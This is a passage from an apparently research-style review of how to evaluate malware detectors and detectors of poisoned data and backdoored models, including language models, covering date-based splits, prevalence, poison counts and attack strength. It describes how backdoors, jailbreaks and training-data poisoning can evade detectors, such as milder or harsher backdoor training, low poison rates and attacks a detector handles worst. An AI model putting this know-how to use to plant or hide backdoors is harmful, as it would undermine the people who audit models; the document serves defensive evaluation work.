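| By date | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| By date | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Correcting only one of the two biases leaves every F1 score at 0.80 or above. A paper that split its data properly by date but tested on 90% malware could still report a plausible-looking 0.84 for DeepDrebin. That is a poor result for such a test set, because flagging every app as malware would give a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. At 10% malware, flagging every app gives an F1 of only 0.18.

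The biases can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid, a third detector in the original study, had the highest published score, an F1 of up to 0.99 in a setting with 86% malware. Under all three constraints, its AUT over 24 months was 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for the neural network. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a similar problem in network intrusion detection, where careful studies disagree about whether random forests, deep feed-forward networks or recurrent networks work best. Le attributes this mainly to differences in how the studies tested them.

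### Where the loss was smaller

The neural network's lead did not last. Pendlebury and colleagues had suggested that its internal representation of apps might age more slowly, but warned that this might not hold in general. In the larger dataset, the network led by 0.64 to 0.61 over the first 24 months, entirely because of its results in the second year. It trailed in the first, third and fourth years, and the two detectors were practically equal over all 48 months, so a two-year test would have shown an advantage that disappeared over four years.

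Detectors of Windows and PDF malware performed better over time than Android detectors. Kan and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector on three months of EMBER, a public dataset, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, which leaves attackers fewer new features to use.

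Neither result is directly comparable with the Android results. The PDF test lasted only ten weeks, which may be too short for much to change. In the Windows dataset, EMBER, a file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, and malware that so many engines recognize may also be easier for a new detector to catch. But the 2018 EMBER data was deliberately chosen to include harder malware, which caused part of the decline in that test.

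More recent figures also point to a milder decline outside Android. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of an EMBER detector fell from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. Researchers therefore can't use the Android result to estimate how far other detectors' scores will fall. The size of the drop depends on how quickly the attacks change, which researchers have to measure separately for each kind of attack.

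### Longer records and remaining problems

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. The malware covers 1,380 families, plus more than 150,000 samples that fit no known family. The researchers trained four types of detector on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. The best performer on the baseline was LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees:

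| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As with Drebin, the detector got worse over time because it missed more malware, not because it raised more false alarms. Someone who monitored only its false alarms would have concluded that it was improving. Its scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024, so a test on any single later year could have given a very different impression.

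LAMDA deliberately does not follow the constraint on class ratios. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware so that detectors would see more kinds of malware, but the dataset is about 37% malware. The class ratio affects the F1 scores but not the shares of missed malware and false positives. At 10% malware, the error rates in the first row would give an F1 of about 0.88 instead of 0.97, so the balanced data make the starting performance look better than it would be in practice.

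Meeting all three constraints doesn't guarantee a trustworthy score. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both meet them and cover the same years. Five detectors scored consistently higher on one than on the other. The dataset with the lower scores matches the one Kan and colleagues used in number of apps, period, type of date and labelling rule, so the AUT of about 0.50 partly reflects these choices.

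An app's "date" can mean when it was created, when it was published in a store, or when someone first submitted it to VirusTotal. Attackers can easily change the creation date, and old malware often comes back into circulation years later. When Chow and colleagues sampled apps by creation date from the 2019 and 2025 versions of an app archive, they got different mixtures of malware families for the same years. They recommend publication dates for tests meant to represent an app store. They also warn of "temporal luck", where the single date chosen to split training data from test data happens to favour a detector.

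### How common the problems are

Arp and colleagues looked for ten such pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the detector had some access to information it would not have in practice. This includes what they call temporal snooping, or ignoring the order of events in the data. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

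Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of security research with language models in *Chasing Shadows*. They checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The most relevant pitfall here is data leakage, where a model sees test data during training. It was present or likely in 65% of the papers. To measure its effect, they trained a model to find vulnerable code and added 20% of the test set to its training data, which raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

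Leakage that seems likely does not always occur. Evertz and colleagues asked seven language models to complete texts and code from a well-known public dataset of vulnerabilities, and none reproduced any item. The researchers still recommend using test data from after a model's training cutoff. This advice matters for any poisoning detector that uses a language model as a judge.

Researchers now commonly refer to these constraints. For example, *DRMD* (2025), which describes a new malware detector, lists all three as requirements for a valid test.

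### What carries over to poisoning detectors

Pendlebury and colleagues say that applying their method elsewhere requires large datasets with dates, knowledge of realistic class ratios, and enough detail to reproduce existing detectors. Research on poisoning often provides enough detail but largely lacks such datasets and knowledge of realistic class ratios.

Malware authors try to evade antivirus products in general, and few of them have heard of Drebin. Tests on dated malware, like tests on future attacks, therefore don't measure how well a detector withstands attacks aimed at it in particular. Pendlebury and colleagues describe such attacks as an artificial worst case of change over time and leave them for separate tests.

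*REPLICANT* (2026) suggests that detecting later malware and resisting evasion need different remedies. Updating malware detectors with newly labelled samples gave the best scores on later malware, but attackers with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded about 98% of the time. Training on evasion attempts stopped nearly all of these attacks but helped little with later malware. Combining the two methods worked better on later malware than evasion training alone, but attackers succeeded about 19% of the time.

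| Part of the method | In malware research | For poisoning detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training before testing | Each app has a date, though its meaning varies | Carries over, but the date that matters is when an attack became public, and the detector's design must be older too |
| Both classes from the same period | Goodware and malware from the same months | Carries over: clean and poisoned items should also share their sources, model architectures and training code |
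| Realistic class ratio | Estimates from 6% to 16% for Android | The rule carries over, but there are no comparable estimates of how many datasets or models are poisoned |
| AUT | Monthly slots with at least 1,000 apps | The formula carries over, but slots must be longer because few new attacks appear in a month |
| Number of attack families | 1,380 in LAMDA | Does not carry over: most papers test one to five attacks, and a thousand models with the same backdoor still represent one family |
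| Natural stream of attacks | Archives collect malware that criminals release | Does not carry over: researchers make the poison themselves from published methods, so the dates are those of papers |
| Labels | Antivirus engines, which can disagree or change their verdicts | Easier in one respect, because testers know which items they poisoned |
| Attackers who target the detector | Mostly absent from dated collections | Does not carry over: an attacker may have read the paper on the detector, which calls for a separate test |

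## Splitting attacks by date

A temporal split for backdoor detectors sorts attack methods, not samples, by the date each method became public. BadNets became public in 2017, so a dataset poisoned with it last week still contains a 2017 attack.

### The procedure

1. **List the attacks and date them.** Include every attack that the detector could in principle catch, and record when it first became public and where that date comes from.
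2. **Group the attacks into families.** Write down the grouping before running any test. As Kan and colleagues warn for malware, one variant in the training set may give away the rest of its family.
3. **Freeze the detector and date it.** Publishing a cryptographic hash of its files, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them, lets outsiders check the date.
4. **Divide the families at the cutoff date.** A family is as old as its oldest member. Families from before the cutoff go on the design side, where designers may use them for training and tuning. Families from after the cutoff go on the test side. Later variants of an old family fit on neither side: they are too new for training, but catching them doesn't show that the detector can handle a new mechanism. They need a separate score.
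5. **Repeat with other cutoff dates.** This reduces the influence of temporal luck.

In a strict test, the cutoff can't be earlier than the freeze date. Testers can still choose an earlier cutoff and retrain the detector on older attacks only, which may be the only way to get enough test families. But the detector's inventors chose its design after reading about the newer attacks, so this is only a held-out test split by date. A better way to get an early cutoff is to use an old detector. For example, testers can run a detector from 2019, unchanged, on attacks from 2020 and later.

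### Which date counts

An attack should be dated by its earliest public version, usually a preprint, because detector designers could have read about it from then on. SIG's preprint had been public for almost two years by the end of 2020, and the reference list of *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) gives a conference version from 2019. Abad and colleagues date SIG to 2021, so using their date with a cutoff at the end of 2020 would wrongly put it in the test set.

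Publication years can also be too late because journals sometimes post articles online before the year of their volume. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026), a review of backdoor attacks on models that several parties train together, lists an attack that appeared online on 13 July 2026, although its journal volume is dated 2027. The reviewers therefore did not rely on the publication year alone. Some conferences also post submissions on open review sites, occasionally months before a preprint appears, so testers should look for earlier versions of any attack dated close to the cutoff.

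A detector's date is the date of the last change to anything that affects its output. Dating attacks early and detectors late puts doubtful cases on the design side of the split.

### Which attacks belong together

Published groupings of attacks disagree. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) sorts eleven attacks into four categories: static triggers, dynamic triggers, clean-label attacks and "clean-image" attacks. It classes both WaNet and BppAttack as dynamic. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead describes attacks by four traits: whether the trigger is visible, whether it covers the whole input, whether it is added to the input, and whether it varies from sample to sample. WaNet and BppAttack differ in the last two. If a detector trained on WaNet catches BppAttack, it has caught a new variant under the first scheme, but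 arguably a new family under the second.

One workable rule is to treat a later attack as a new family if it changes the property that the detector relies on. Someone other than the detector's designers should apply the rule before anyone has seen a score. Otherwise, whoever applies it may be tempted to reclassify a missed family as out of scope or a caught variant as a new family.

Some cases are still unclear. Hidden Killer, a text attack from 2021, rewrites sentences into a rare grammatical structure that acts as the trigger. *TrojText* (2023) uses the same kind of trigger but inserts the backdoor by changing weights in a trained model. TrojText is probably a variant for a detector of backdoored models that looks for unusual triggers, but it may be a new family for one that looks for traces of poisoned training. A detector of poisoned samples can't be tested on it, because there are no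 poisoned samples to find. Where both groupings are reasonable, testers should report the score under each.

A re-implementation keeps the date of the original attack. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a new defence on three text attacks, including a version of BadNets that selects its trigger words automatically. This version counts as a 2017 attack because, although its code is new, its mechanism dates from that year.

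A re-implemented attack can also be much weaker than the original. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. With a faint pattern over the whole image as the trigger, the reproduction's attack success rate was 99.7%, close to the published 99.8%. With a small patch in the corner, it was 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%. A detector's score on the weak corner-patch version would be little evidence of how it handles the published attack.

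*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) left out an attack called LIRA after it performed poorly in early runs. That was reasonable, but testers should set exclusion rules in advance and list the attacks they exclude. New attacks are probably the hardest to reproduce because fewer toolkits include them, so unreported exclusions would tend to remove the attacks that a split by date needs.

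Many new families have only one member. It makes sense to keep them and create several poisoned datasets or models for each, with different triggers and target classes, but these still count as one family. The results can also depend on chance in the detector's training. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained detectors of malicious network traffic with one attack family left out, and repeated each experiment five times with different random samples. One neural network caught 88% of the botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. A random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. The botnet family was small, with 221 test records per run, but the port scans had 2,309, so a shortage of test data can't explain the variation in port scan results. Testers should therefore ask for several trained copies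 of any detector that learns from examples.

### An example with a cutoff at the end of 2022

The table below shows the procedure applied to eleven image and text attacks. The older ones are BadNets, SIG, Hidden Killer, *WaNet* (2021), *Narcissus* (2022) and *BITE* (2022). Narcissus adds a pattern to correctly labelled images, and BITE links many trigger words to the target label.

Five attacks came later. One is TrojText. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) makes a model behave as if the user had added a hidden instruction whenever a certain topic comes up. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines the grammatical structure from Hidden Killer with the subjunctive mood. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the backdoor activates only after a delay.

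| Attack | First public | Family | Place in the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | August 2017 | Fixed pattern, wrong labels | Design |
| SIG | February 2019 | Added pattern, correct labels | Design |
| WaNet | February 2021 | Image warping | Design |
| Hidden Killer | 2021 | Sentence structure | Design |
| Narcissus | April 2022 | Added pattern, correct labels | Design |
| BITE | May 2022 | Many trigger words | Design |
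| TrojText | March 2023 | Sentence structure | Later variant |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | July 2023 | Hidden instruction tied to a topic | Test |
| FLIP | October 2023 | Changed labels only | Test |
| Dual-Trigger | December 2024 | Sentence structure | Later variant |
| Delayed backdoor | March 2026 | Delayed activation | Test |

The test side has three new families. If the testers had instead picked three of the eleven attacks at random, only one of the 165 possible choices would have given these three. In 56 choices, about a third, the test set would contain no new family. In 108, about two-thirds, the sentence-structure family would be on both sides, so the detector would train on one member and be tested on another. Randomly splitting the individual poisoned datasets or models would be an even weaker test, because every attack would probably appear on both sides.

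Leaving out one attack at a time takes eleven rounds, each training the detector on the other ten attacks. In the round that tests Hidden Killer, the detector has already trained on TrojText and Dual-Trigger, which use the same kind of trigger. In the round that tests FLIP, it has trained on attacks from 2024 and 2026. The training attacks are all older than the test attack only in the round that tests the delayed backdoor. Leaving out whole families keeps variants of the test attack out of the training set, but the detector can still train on attacks newer than the one it is tested on.

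The example mixes images and text for illustration. Most real detectors handle only one of the two, so an image detector would have one new family to be tested on, FLIP, and a text detector would have two. Even if a detector caught all three families, and they were a random sample of future ones, the true share it catches could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

With the same attacks and grouping, a cutoff at the end of 2020 leaves six new families to test on, while a cutoff at the end of 2023 leaves only one. The earlier cutoff is more useful statistically, but a strict test then needs a detector from 2020 or earlier.

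### Leaks that a correct split can miss

Even if every attack is on the correct side of the cutoff, information about the test attacks can still reach the detector.

Picking the threshold by the scores on new attacks is test snooping, even if the designers trained only on old ones. A subtler case is a setting that depends on a fact about the attack. SPECTRE, a 2021 detector of poisoned samples, uses the number of poisoned samples to decide how many to remove, which a tester knows but a defender doesn't. Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE can stop the FLIP attack, reducing its success rate to about 1% for one pair of classes, but it deleted 20% of every class when only 3% of the labels were wrong. Thresholds should come from clean data or from attacks on the design side of the split. Zaro, for example, set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless validation traffic.

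Designers may also have read about the test attacks. Testing only on attacks published after the detector's freeze date rules this out. If the freeze date isn't documented, testers can at least assume that the designers knew of every attack the detector's paper cites.

The training cutoff of any language model in the detector matters too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses dated data to test detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine, all in 2023. However, the detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024. The jailbreaks came from public websites, so Llama's original training data may have included some of the test jailbreaks. If so, the test underestimates how quickly such a detector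 becomes outdated.

The last leak affects detectors that try a list of possible triggers. If the list contains the test trigger, the detector doesn't have to find anything. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much this can matter. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that adapts a language model to a task, and many people download adapters from strangers. Lelle trained adapters to recognize prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The poisoned adapters labelled any prompt as harmless if it began with a reference to a particular internet standards document (an RFC).

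The detector puts 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter labels the prompts harmless. It then computes two scores, the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. Lelle included the real trigger among the 21 phrases and openly described it as "a calibration point". The cohort had 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, and the threshold was the lowest that flagged none of the clean adapters.

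| Phrases in the list | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC reference | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Removing only the exact trigger made no difference because the backdoor also responded to other RFC references. In a strongly poisoned adapter, new RFC references activated the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with 17% for similar references to other standards. Deleting the trigger from the list therefore doesn't stop the leak if close variants remain.

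All the misses were adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor itself worked only some of the time. The modest drop to 25 or 26 is still weak evidence that the gap score would catch an unknown attack, because the remaining 15 phrases included references to other standards, which activated the backdoor slightly. Lelle's closest test to an unknown attack used a trigger that resembled nothing in the list, and the gap score failed entirely. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because Lelle set the threshold on the same four clean adapters. A fifth from the same population would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them.

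### New attack types or gradual drift

A detector may score lower on later data because it fails on new kinds of attack, or because the attacks and clean data it already knows have gradually changed. If this drift is the only cause, the detector may need only fresh examples of familiar attacks.

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a June 2026 preprint, separates the two causes by splitting the same data in three ways. The data are records of ten days of network traffic, with 14 types of attack and harmless traffic as a fifteenth class. Different attacks ran on different days. The random split ignores time. The class-stratified temporal split trains on the earliest 60% of each class and tests on the latest 40%, so every attack type appears in training. The plain chronological split divides the whole dataset at a single point in time, so seven attack types appear only in the test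 set. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes.

| Split | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Temporal within each class | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Plain chronological | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Testing on later traffic of known types barely reduced performance, so gradual drift can't explain the collapse. The collapse came from the seven new types, on which the random forest had zero recall.

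Those zeros are partly a result of the measure, though. These models have to name the type of attack, and no classifier can name a type that was missing from its training data. Macro-F1 counts mistaking a new attack for another kind as an error, although in practice that mistake would still raise an alarm. The 0.02 score therefore doesn't measure how many new attacks would be missed by a detector that only chooses between "harmless" and "malicious".

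Zaro ran almost the same comparison with binary detectors on a different dataset, using the earliest 70% of each family for training. The table shows the share of attack records that the detectors caught, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. The last row is an average over six families, each left out in turn.

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, random split | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
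| Known families, later traffic | 99.5% | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Left-out family, later traffic | 69.6% | 37.2% | 18.2% |

New attack families again reduced detection far more than the passage of time did, but the detectors didn't fail on all of them. With a random split, every detector caught practically all traffic from unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, plausibly because ordinary denial-of-service attacks were still in the training data. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans. Zaro also tested a corrected version of the dataset from the June preprint, where the random forest caught an average of 83% of the traffic from left-out families. This test was easier because the detector could train on all the other families regardless of date, but it shows how much the apparent size of the problem depends on the measure and the split.

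The June preprint is good evidence that a random split can hide a complete failure on new attack types, and its comparison of three splits is worth copying, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect will be elsewhere. The ten days were a staged experiment, so the attacks appear in the order the organizers scheduled them, not the order in which attackers developed them. Ten days is also very little time for drift. Zaro's two datasets come from the same institute, so they are not a fully independent check.

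Piet and colleagues covered a longer period and found both effects. The share of jailbreaks that their frozen detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, a noticeable but gradual increase. Of the roughly 3,900 test prompts, 3,000 came from just 76 distinct jailbreaks, reused with different harmful requests. Some of these jailbreaks were already popular in the training month, so the miss rate combines old and new attacks. The researchers dated each of the 76 by the day it had the most net votes on a jailbreak website, not by its first appearance. This suits a simulation of what users are likely to send, but it can put a jailbreak that has been public for weeks in the test set.

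They then tried GCG and AutoDAN, two kinds of attack absent from the dataset, in which an algorithm searches for the jailbreak text. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, even a version of the detector that retrained itself weekly caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. Both attacks date from 2023, so they tested the 2025 detector on held-out attacks rather than future ones. The detector's slow decline on data split by date therefore didn't predict how badly it would do on a mechanism that was new to it.

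A tester can use the later variants in the dated example to test backdoor detectors for drift, and could also apply old attacks such as BadNets to newer datasets and model architectures. If the detector does well on the old attacks in these newer settings but misses FLIP or the delayed backdoor, the new attack mechanisms are the problem. If it already fails on BadNets in a newer architecture, a low score on FLIP can't be attributed to the attack being new.

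## Choosing poison rates, attack strength and clean comparisons

A temporal split determines which attacks go in a test. The tester still has to decide how many items to poison, how well the attacks should work, and which clean items to compare with the poisoned ones.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Test sets for detectors of backdoored models are often half clean and half backdoored. This split makes the estimates of both error rates equally precise, but the real share of backdoored models is surely much lower, so the scores have the same spatial bias as those in malware research.

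The table applies an invented detector, which flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, to 10,000 models.

| Prevalence | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.8% |

With prevalence p, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, precision is Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)). When p is small, precision depends mostly on F. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 1.8%. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would only increase precision to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would increase it to 15%.

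A detector with low precision can still be useful if a slower second check follows each alarm. In the last row, the second check would cover about 509 models to find nine backdoors, which is much less work than inspecting all 10,000. But a company that rejects every flagged model would discard about 55 clean ones for each backdoored one.

### Counting the poison that gets through

For detectors of poisoned samples, the number of poisoned samples missed usually matters more than precision. Suppose a training set has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter removes 95% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It discards about 10,000 clean documents and 237 or 238 poisoned ones, so its precision is about 2%. Losing 1% of the clean data will probably not hurt the model, unless the false alarms are concentrated in some rare kind of text. But whether the backdoor still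 works depends on the 12 or 13 poisoned documents that remain.

The best evidence for counting poisoned documents rather than using a poison rate comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 were enough at every model size and 100 were too few. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and about a twentieth of that share for the largest, so there is no single poison rate at which the attack starts to work. When they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the success of the backdoor that switches the output to German depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the attack success rate.

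By that standard, the 12 or 13 remaining documents are probably harmless. But removing 95% of the poisoned documents doesn't guarantee a harmless number, because an attacker who adds 5,000 will still have 250 after filtering. The size of the dataset matters much less. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the same filter would discard 10 million clean documents and its precision would fall to about 0.002%, but still only 12 or 13 poisoned documents would get through.

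A test should vary the number of poisoned samples and the size of the dataset separately, and report how many poisoned samples remain after filtering. It should also retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate, because a filter can miss many poisoned samples and still defeat the attack, as Spectral Signatures did on CIFAR-10.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack, so testers have to find how many poisoned documents each new attack needs by training models with several different amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Attacks also needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into the same training batches. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove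 that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex data-theft behaviour.

Some poisoning is instead meant to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this damage as a function of the poison rate ε and defines it as P(ε)/P(clean) − 1, where P is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and P(clean) is the perplexity of a matched clean model. For detectors aimed at such attacks, it makes sense to report the poison rate after filtering.

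### What is known about real prevalence

Researchers have estimated how easily someone could poison training data, which is not the same as how often it happens. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that prepare text for training. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. They conclude that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset, and that automated commenting could manage this.

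The 0.13% figure is not an estimate of prevalence, because that share of pages would be poisoned only if an attacker tried every page in the archive. The 0.01% figure in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, is not one either, because it is the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could poison for about $60. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned images, so the attacker would control about 40,000 of them.

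There is also evidence that people are trying to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within months. Neither report measures how much of this material ends up in training data, and much of it is meant to degrade models or spread false claims rather than plant backdoors.

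With so little known, a single assumed prevalence would be hard to defend, so testers can report precision at several values, such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, along with both error rates and the number of items used to measure each. They can also report the prevalence at which half of the alarms are correct, F / (T + F). For the invented detector this is about 5%, so a user who thinks backdoors are rarer than that should expect most alarms to be false.

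Some of the test datasets should contain no poison, since that may be the most common case in practice. Every alarm on such a dataset is false, so any detector that raises one has zero precision, and only the false positive rate distinguishes a good detector from a bad one.

### Backdoors trained more or less intensely than usual

Benchmarks tend to build backdoored models with ordinary training settings, but an attacker can use others. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters, using three detectors that had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger, and the third is a classifier that learns from the weights of example models. The researchers built their own backdoored models with default, milder or harsher training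 on the poisoned data.

The comparison covered 18 settings, spanning two datasets, three types of trigger and three detectors. Milder and harsher training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, the classifier's detection rate on the hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The backdoors still worked after milder training, with an average attack success rate between 74% and 91%, depending on the dataset and trigger, and accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

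The two changes broke different assumptions behind the detectors. After milder training, even the correct trigger had too weak an effect for a reconstruction method to recognize it reliably. Harsher training left little to guide the search for a trigger and made the models' weights unlike those the classifier had learned from. Most harshly trained backdoors had a 100% success rate, so the most effective backdoors were not the easiest to detect, and a test that added only weaker attacks would have missed this.

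The 2024 study used one small language model, RoBERTa-base, so its percentages are weak evidence of how well detectors work on today's models. However, any benchmark can easily reuse its method by including several training intensities for each attack and reporting the results for each intensity separately.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, made attacks harder to detect by using the lowest poison rate that still gave a high attack success rate. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 training images. UNICORN, a detector that reconstructs triggers, correctly identified 54% of the backdoored models, whereas the UNICORN paper reported 95% at a poison rate of 5%.

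These two figures come from different papers, so differences in models or code could explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also tested a detector called MMBD on three other attacks and found much higher detection rates when they raised the poison rate, which is cleaner evidence that the rate matters.

UNICORN's 54% detection rate overstates its usefulness, because it also flagged 48% of the clean models. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a detection counted only if UNICORN named the right target class. BTI-DBF's detection rate fell from a published 100% to 72%, and it also flagged every clean model. With a stricter threshold, it identified only 12% of the backdoored models and still flagged 60% of the clean ones. MMBD did better despite the low poison rates, identifying 82% of the same backdoored models and flagging 14% of the clean ones.

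Each of these percentages comes from ten models, which the researchers scanned five times with different random starting points. Repeated scans show how stable a detector is on those ten models, but they don't replace testing more models.

### What a success filter removes

Testers often discard backdoored models in which the attack didn't work well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. They tested DistScan, a detector for models that locate and label objects in pictures. DistScan compares how often each class appears in a model's raw predictions on clean pictures with how often it appeared in the training data, and flags the model if the two frequencies differ too much.

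The researchers scored each model by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds and labels objects. They kept a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.6 on clean pictures and below 0.05 on pictures with the trigger, so the trigger had to stop the model from detecting nearly all objects. The final pool had 288 models, 72 of them clean. DistScan's average accuracy was 97%.

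This filter is reasonable because a detector shouldn't lose points for passing a model when the attack failed completely and left no backdoor to find. But a high threshold for attack success also removes backdoors that work some of the time, and these may be the ones a detector misses. An attack that eliminates nearly all of a model's correct detections plausibly shifts its raw predictions more than a subtler attack would, so DistScan's 97% may not hold for subtler ones.

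Suppose a tester trains 100 backdoored models. In 60 of them the trigger almost always works, and the detector catches 57. In the other 40 it works about half the time, and the detector catches 16. The detection rate is 73% across all 100 models, but 95% if the tester excludes the 40 with weaker backdoors. The adapters that Lelle's detector missed when its list had no RFC phrases fit this pattern.

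The minimum success rate should depend on what is useful to an attacker. A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testers should fix this minimum in advance and report detection rates separately for weak, moderate and strong backdoors.

### Averages that hide the hardest cases

An average attack success rate can also hide big differences between individual attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied poisoning that makes a model misclassify one particular picture without a trigger. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time in 58.67% of the combinations and less than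 40% of the time in 17.44%.

They could also predict which pictures would be hard to attack by training clean models repeatedly and recording how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. The attack success rate was 47.28% for the 50 planes classified correctly most often, compared with 93.83% for the 50 classified correctly least often. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting attack results on the hardest targets. The prediction failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes and fewer pictures of each.

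The study doesn't cover backdoors, and the researchers say their difficulty depends largely on the choice of trigger. Its percentages therefore don't apply to backdoors, but averages cause the same problem there. A detector's hardest cases are attacks that work well and still evade it. MMBD-CSO, Yang and colleagues' improved version of MMBD, identified an average of 84.5% of backdoored models over eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It identified all of the models for three of the attacks but only 36% for BppAttack, so an attacker who knew these results would naturally choose BppAttack. A report should give the lowest detection rate among working attacks next to the average.

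### Clean models with the same history

A detector can score well without detecting backdoors if the clean and backdoored models also differ in other ways. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests of a scanner on open language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both in their clean form and with backdoors added. Using the same starting models rules out differences in architecture or original training data. But adding a backdoor usually involves fine-tuning, so if the clean models are untouched originals, a detector may learn to recognize fine-tuning instead.

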